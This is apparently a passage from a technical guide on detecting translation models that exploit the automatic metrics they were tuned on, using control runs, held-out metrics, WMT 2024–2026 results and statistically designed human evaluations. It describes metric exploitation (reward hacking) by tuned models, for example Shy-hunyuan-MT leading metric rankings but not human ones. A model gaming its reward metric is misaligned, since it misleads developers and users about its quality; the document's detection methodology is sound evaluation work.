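The same arithmetic applies to LLM detectors. If 20 percent of outputs exploited a metric and both detectors caught every one, then at their false-alarm rates in *RH-Detect*, 92 percent of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's alarms would be correct, compared with 41 percent of GPT-5 Nano's. Both percentages would be lower if exploitation were rarer.

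### Choosing thresholds and metrics

The developer should set the alarm's threshold using runs that had no metric to exploit. They can train the same model for about as long on ordinary human translations, with several random seeds, and measure how much the held-out scores change. The alarm should fire only when the tuned model's scores change more than the scores in these control runs usually do. Such a control would have prevented the accusation in the Yoruba case.

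Running several seeds matters because a significance test on one run measures only part of the noise. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues resampled the test sentences 1,000 times, which shows whether a result depends on a few sentences but not whether another training run would give the same result. If the chrF scores of runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.42, so a fall of less than about 0.85 points could easily be noise. Averaging three runs on each side lowers that threshold to about 0.5.

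It is best to choose one pair of metrics and one rule before training. If a developer watches seven held-out metrics, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, at least one will raise an alarm on 30 percent of runs without exploitation. In the illustrative example, even if the seven metrics together caught 90 percent of the exploiting runs, only 43 percent of their alarms would be correct.

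For a model tuned with COMETKiwi, the held-out metric can be MetricX or a checked LLM judge, as in the earlier ranking of candidates. A lexical metric can serve as a second, looser alarm, but its threshold shouldn't come from ordinary comparisons between versions of one system. Kocmi and colleagues found that a gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with human judgment about 90 percent of the time for successive versions of a system, but only about 55 percent of the time for unrelated systems. Heavy tuning may change a model's wording so much that the lower figure is more accurate, even though the tuned model is technically a new version of the old one.

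Neither metric will detect an error that both share, so the developer should also run the earlier checks for length, language, repetition and copying at every checkpoint. Each check needs its own threshold, set from the same control runs. If output length changes suddenly, someone should read the outputs, even if every metric is still rising.

When the alarm fires, the developer can pause the run, keep the checkpoint with the best held-out score, and have people compare its outputs with the latest ones. Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score makes that metric part of the tuning. The developer should also have people make the same comparison for a few runs that did not trigger the alarm, since there is no other way to find out how much exploitation it misses.

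## Settling the question with human judges

When an evaluator scores a tuned model on $k$ metrics, the change in each score is the change in quality plus the change in that metric's error. This gives the evaluator $k$ known numbers and $k+1$ unknown ones, and each additional metric adds one known and one unknown. Evaluators usually deal with this by assuming that a metric's errors are about as large as they were on earlier systems that people rated. Tuning makes that assumption less reliable, and a correction such as MintAdjust only partly fixes the problem. Human ratings of the tuned model's own output provide the missing measurement of quality.

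### Three years of the WMT contest

WMT's organizers have compared automatic and human rankings of the same systems for years, and recently the two have differed most visibly for systems tuned to metrics. One such system was Tower-v2, listed as Unbabel-Tower70B in 2024. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators ranked it first, ties included, in 8 of the 11 language pairs in which it had led the automatic ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model that the organizers added, won 9. The organizers think the automatic ranking was probably biased because it shared COMET with Tower-v2's decoder, though the ranking actually used the closely related COMETKiwi. Tower-v2 was still the best system that any team entered, so it was strong, but less so than its automatic ranking suggested.

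For 2025, the organizers broadened AutoRank. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a combination of five scores: MetricX, XCOMET, COMETKiwi, and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, working from a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. To put the scores on a common scale, they took each system's average $x$ on a metric and computed

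$$z = \frac{x - x_{\text{median}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{25}}$$

where $x_{25}$ is the 25th percentile of all systems. Using the 25th percentile instead of the worst score keeps one terrible system from squeezing the others together. They then averaged the five $z$ values and stretched the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got $N$, the number of systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where the neural metrics are unproven, they used chrF++ alone.

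Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on AutoRank in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. In *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they fine-tuned Hunyuan-7B on translations from several leading language models and also used reinforcement learning. According to the WMT25 findings, the rewards were a larger XCOMET model and GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. The organizers had included GEMBA-ESA in AutoRank partly to reduce the bias toward systems that use reranking, but some teams had used it as a reward. Of the five scores in AutoRank, only MetricX was not closely related to any of Shy-hunyuan-MT's rewards.

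These are some of its results from human judges. The scores run from 0 to 100. A range of ranks means that the annotators' scores did not clearly separate the systems.

| Direction | AutoRank | Human rank | Human score | Best other machine system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.0 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Russian | 1.0 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 1.0 | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
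| English to Icelandic | 1.0 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that human annotators evaluated. In the human rankings, it kept a share of first place in only two, English to Italian and English to Korean. It was second, or tied for second, in five more, which is impressive for its size. Among open models with at most 20 billion parameters, it won 10 language pairs.

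Kocmi and colleagues say only that the rewards may explain the gap between the two rankings. In Egyptian Arabic, another likely cause is that many systems wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The four evaluated systems with the best AutoRank scores there all got human scores below 4. Quality estimation metrics would probably miss this error, as they do other output in the wrong language, even if no one had tuned systems to them.

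Switching to a lexical metric didn't reliably help either. chrF++ correctly placed Shy-hunyuan-MT well down the list for Bhojpuri, but ranked it first for Maasai, where annotators gave it 4.8 out of 100. (The human translation got only 9.6.)

Systems tuned to metrics can still do well with human judges. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Algharb, a system that used reinforcement learning and a form of MBR decoding. For English to Chinese translation, it had an AutoRank of 4.2 but came first with human judges, narrowly ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT. An evaluator who marked down every metric-tuned system by a fixed amount would have misjudged it.

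The automatic results also reached the public before the human results. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that its ranking might favor systems that use reranking and that the human results would replace it. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* nevertheless reported that Tencent's models had taken the top spot in 30 of 31 language pairs. Fifteen of those 30 pairs had no human evaluation.

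### The 2026 contest

In 2025, the organizers also used AutoRank to decide which systems people would judge. They took the eight best systems from the smaller open category and then added the next best until they had about 18 per language pair. A system that the metrics underrated could therefore miss the human evaluation and keep its AutoRank position as its official result. For 2026, WMT announced that people would judge every system by comparing translations directly, and would see weaker systems less often as the evaluation went on.

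The 2026 human ratings include a useful test of metric-guided selection. Kanojia and colleagues used MetricX, with a penalty for output in the wrong language, to select translations from seven models' outputs, and entered the selected translations. They calculated from the released ratings that their entry ranked 13th of 44 systems, with an average ESA score of 75.8.

The entry's quality depended heavily on which model's translation MetricX had selected. When the translation came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the entry scored within about two points of the six strongest systems on the same segments. When it came from one of the smaller open models, such as TranslateGemma, the entry scored 14 to 17 points below all six. Gemini's own entry averaged 82.8 on one group of segments and 82.5 on the other, so harder segments do not explain the drop.

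MetricX had also given TranslateGemma the best average score in 11 of 16 language pairs. Kanojia and colleagues point out that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models to the same families of metrics that the selector used, which could explain the preference, though they didn't test this. Annotators also judged spoken passages against the video, while the metrics had only an automatic transcript. But the lack of video can't be the whole explanation, because on spoken passages the selected GPT-5.5 and Gemini translations did about as well as the strongest systems.

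Because the older metrics are weak, some teams have switched to stronger LLM judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes another WMT26 entry, reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead. But LLM judges can still make large mistakes. The judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3, and machine translations that people had corrected an average rank of 1.3. The paper suggests that either the translations from scratch were less polished or the judge penalized their freer wording. The first explanation is unlikely, because the translations from scratch ranked first among all 44 systems in Kanojia and colleagues' calculation.

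### Comparing the tuned model with its own baseline

To find out whether tuning improved a model, human judges have to compare the tuned model with the same model before tuning. Even a perfect contest between different systems would not show this. Shy-hunyuan-MT's competitors differed from it in size, training data and much else, and nobody entered the version from before reinforcement learning. If a metric was used only to select among candidate outputs, comparing the selected output with a random candidate from the same pool isolates the metric's effect. Comparing it with greedy output, as Kovacs and colleagues did, shows whether the selection is worth using.

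The evaluator removes the model names and shows each annotator both translations of a passage in random order, along with the surrounding document. Because the same person judges both, most of that person's strictness cancels out of the difference between the scores. Several annotators should still share the work, since 500 judgments from one person may mainly reflect that person's taste.

Some of the segments should be a random sample, and the rest should come from those where the metrics disagree, such as the quadrant where COMET rose and chrF fell. The extra segments would distort the average unless the evaluator weights the results. If group $g$ makes up a share $W_g$ of the test set and its sampled segments have an average difference of $\bar{d}_g$, the overall difference is

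$$\bar{d} = \sum_g W_g\,\bar{d}_g$$

Suppose the metrics disagree on a quarter of the test set, and the evaluator samples 250 segments from that quarter and 250 from the rest. Annotators find the tuned model one point worse where the metrics disagree and one point better elsewhere. The plain average of the 500 differences is zero, which would suggest that tuning achieved nothing. Weighting each group by its share of the test set gives $0.25 \times (-1) + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is a real improvement overall, though with a serious fault in a minority of segments.

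This design gives a less precise average than a fully random sample of the same size. If the differences vary equally in both groups, the 500 segments estimate the average only as precisely as 400 random ones would. The evaluator would need 625 segments to match 500 random ones, but the extra work is often justified by the closer look at the disputed segments.

WMT no longer rates a purely random sample of its test data. In 2025, the organizers had people rate the half on which systems' translations differed most. This is an efficient way to rank systems, but an unweighted average of those ratings doesn't measure how well a system translates ordinary text.

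The evaluator also has to decide in advance what to average over. When Kanojia and colleagues averaged their entry's scores within each document first, it dropped from 13th to 20th place. Every spoken document counted as a single segment, while a software document could contain 37, so averaging by document gave much more weight to speech, the entry's weakest material. The same change raised human corrections of machine translations from eighth place to second. Either method is valid, but an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

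### How many segments to judge

The number of segments depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting, $\delta$, and on how much the difference between the two models varies from segment to segment, measured by its standard deviation $\sigma$. For the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$, the formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

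As an illustration, take a true difference of 0.5 MQM points, half a minor error per segment, and a standard deviation of 4. Then $n$ is $7.84 \times 16 / 0.25$, or about 500. The chance of detecting the difference, called the power, falls quickly with fewer segments:

| Segments | Power |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 200 | 42% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

Several of the human evaluations described earlier used about 50 segments per comparison. A study of that size can confirm a large improvement, but in this example it would miss the true difference six times out of seven. Any significant difference it did find would be exaggerated, because with 50 segments an observed difference must be at least 1.1 points to be significant.

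A small random sample can also miss a rare fault. If 2 percent of the outputs are badly wrong, a sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them.

The required number grows if segments from the same document tend to change together. With $m$ segments per document and a correlation of $r$ between their differences, it becomes $n(1 + (m-1)r)$. Ten segments per document and a correlation of only 0.1 would raise it from 500 to 950. Sampling fewer segments from more documents reduces this increase, although annotators then read more context for each judgment.

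To prove exploitation, the evaluator has to rule out a worthwhile gain, and a nonsignificant result alone doesn't do that. The confidence interval shows whether the data rule it out. With 500 independent segments in this example, the 95 percent interval extends about 0.35 points either side of the observed difference. If the tuned model is ahead by 0.1, the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.45, which excludes an improvement of 0.5. With 50 segments, it would run from about −1.0 to 1.2, which is too wide to exclude either an improvement or a decline of 0.5.

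### Judging several translations at once

The standard deviation of 4 is partly under the evaluator's control. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of $s$, and the two models' scores for the same segment correlate at $r$, then

$$\sigma = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $s = 5$ and $r = 0.68$, $\sigma$ is 4. If judges scored the two models on different segments, the scores would be uncorrelated, and each model would need about 1,570 segments instead of 500.

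In ordinary ESA, annotators score one translation at a time. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) has them score several translations of the same source together. This should make the scores for each segment easier to compare, since the annotator reads the source once and can apply the same standard to every version. If showing the translations together raised the correlation in this example from 0.68 to 0.8, the number of segments needed would drop from 500 to about 310. An annotator who sees that one version says "until Monday" and another "on Monday" also has a reason to check the source.

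Direct comparison may have drawbacks too. Annotators might overlook a mistake that both translations share because it doesn't stand out, although this would have little effect on the difference between the models. Scores may also depend on which other translations were on the screen, which would make it risky to compare scores from different sessions. The evaluator should therefore show translations from the tuned model and its baseline in the same session.

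### Combining human ratings with metric scores

Metrics can reduce the number of human ratings even when nobody trusts them to decide the result. Prediction-powered evaluation uses a metric to estimate the difference on a large set of segments, then uses human ratings of a small random sample to correct that estimate. Let $F_i$ be the metric's difference between the tuned and untuned output on segment $i$, and $D_i$ the human difference. With $N$ segments in total, of which people rate $n$, the estimate is

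$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rated } i}\left(D_i - \lambda F_i\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the metric counts. With $\lambda = 0$ this is just the average human difference.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the metric, rescaled to MQM points, shows a gain of 2.0 over 10,000 segments. On the 500 segments that annotators rated, the metric shows a gain of 2.1 but their ratings show 0.5, so the metric overstates the gain by 1.6 points. The corrected estimate is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4. Because the correction subtracts the exaggeration, even an exploited metric doesn't bias the result.

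What exploitation can do is remove the saving. If $N$ is much larger than $n$ and the evaluator chooses the best $\lambda$, the method needs only $1 - \rho^2$ times as many human ratings, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric's differences and the human ones:

| Correlation with human differences | Human ratings needed instead of 500 |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 250 |
| 0.50 | 375 |
| 0.32 | 450 |
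| 0.10 | 495 |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares metrics by how many human ratings they save. By that standard, current metrics may help only modestly with close comparisons. In DiIanni and Deutsch's test, COMET's correlation with human scores was 0.32 when they compared translations of the same segment, which would save about 50 of 500 ratings.

Tuning can reduce the saving further. In the earlier model of selection, the correlation between metric and quality fell from 0.71 to 0.32 among the highest-scoring outputs. A saving of half the ratings would shrink to a tenth of them. Kanojia and colleagues found a similar weakness in the WMT25 data. Among the translations that people had rated best for each paragraph, COMETKiwi's correlation with human scores was only 0.07. Although this selection used human scores rather than a metric, the translations' narrow range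 of quality likewise leaves only small differences for a metric to detect.

A poor choice of $\lambda$ can make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone. With $\lambda = 1$ and a large $N$, this happens when the standard deviation of the metric's differences is more than $2\rho$ times that of the human differences. At a correlation of 0.32, a metric whose differences vary 64 percent as much as the human differences therefore adds no precision. The evaluator can avoid this problem by estimating $\lambda$ from the rated segments, and can also use a held-out metric, whose errors the tuning has probably inflated less.

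The most serious mistake would be to take the correction from another system. If the same metric overstated differences by only 0.1 points on earlier, untuned models, an evaluator who reused that figure would estimate the tuned model's gain at 1.9 points instead of 0.4. The human ratings have to cover both the tuned model and its baseline, and the evaluator needs new ratings after any further tuning.

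### What human judges miss

Human ratings also have measurement error. In the WMT25 evaluation, the correlation between annotators who had scored the same passages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. English to Chinese and English to Japanese, with about 40 annotators each, had correlations of only 0.23 and 0.28. High agreement can just mean that the systems are easy to tell apart. Average scores ran from 0.9 to 78.5 for Egyptian Arabic, but only from 70.5 to 88.4 for Chinese. A tuned model and its baseline are usually close in quality, so the lower correlations are probably a better guide to the agreement an evaluator should expect.

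Random disagreement between annotators makes a result less precise but doesn't favor either model. With a fixed budget, having people judge new segments is usually better than collecting second opinions on the same ones. Having two or more annotators judge the same few dozen segments is enough to check that they understand the task the same way.

Errors that favor one model are more dangerous because a larger sample doesn't remove them. Annotators may overrate fluent text, especially if they are tired or don't check every sentence against the source. A neural metric can also overrate fluent mistakes, so tuning a model on it may produce the errors that people are most likely to overlook.

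For example, suppose the untuned model's errors are worth 2.0 MQM points per segment and annotators find 80 percent of them, giving it a score of 1.6. The tuned model is slightly worse, with errors worth 2.2 points, but its smoother wording hides more of them and annotators find only 60 percent. Its score is about 1.3, so the human evaluation wrongly shows an improvement.

One model's errors may be harder to notice than the other's. To check, the evaluator can plant known errors, such as a changed number or a missing "not", in some of both models' outputs and compare how many the annotators find. The evaluator leaves those segments out of the final average. WMT dropped its quality-control checks in 2025 because they were expensive and unreliable. Instead, it gave every annotator one identical task, which lets evaluators estimate how strict each person is. This task is good for identifying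 careless or unusually harsh annotators, but it can't be used to tell whether one model's errors are harder to notice.

Protocols based on marking errors may also miss what makes a translation good. Literary texts got the highest scores in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that annotators may have given high marks to translations that had no technical errors but failed to capture the author's voice. They also suggest that annotators' preferences for certain styles or words could help explain why human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. For English to Serbian, a researcher with experience in human translation separately recorded unusually good idiomatic passages as well as errors. An evaluator who expects tuning to make the wording freer could ask annotators to mark both, because an error count doesn't change when a better phrase replaces a merely correct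 one.
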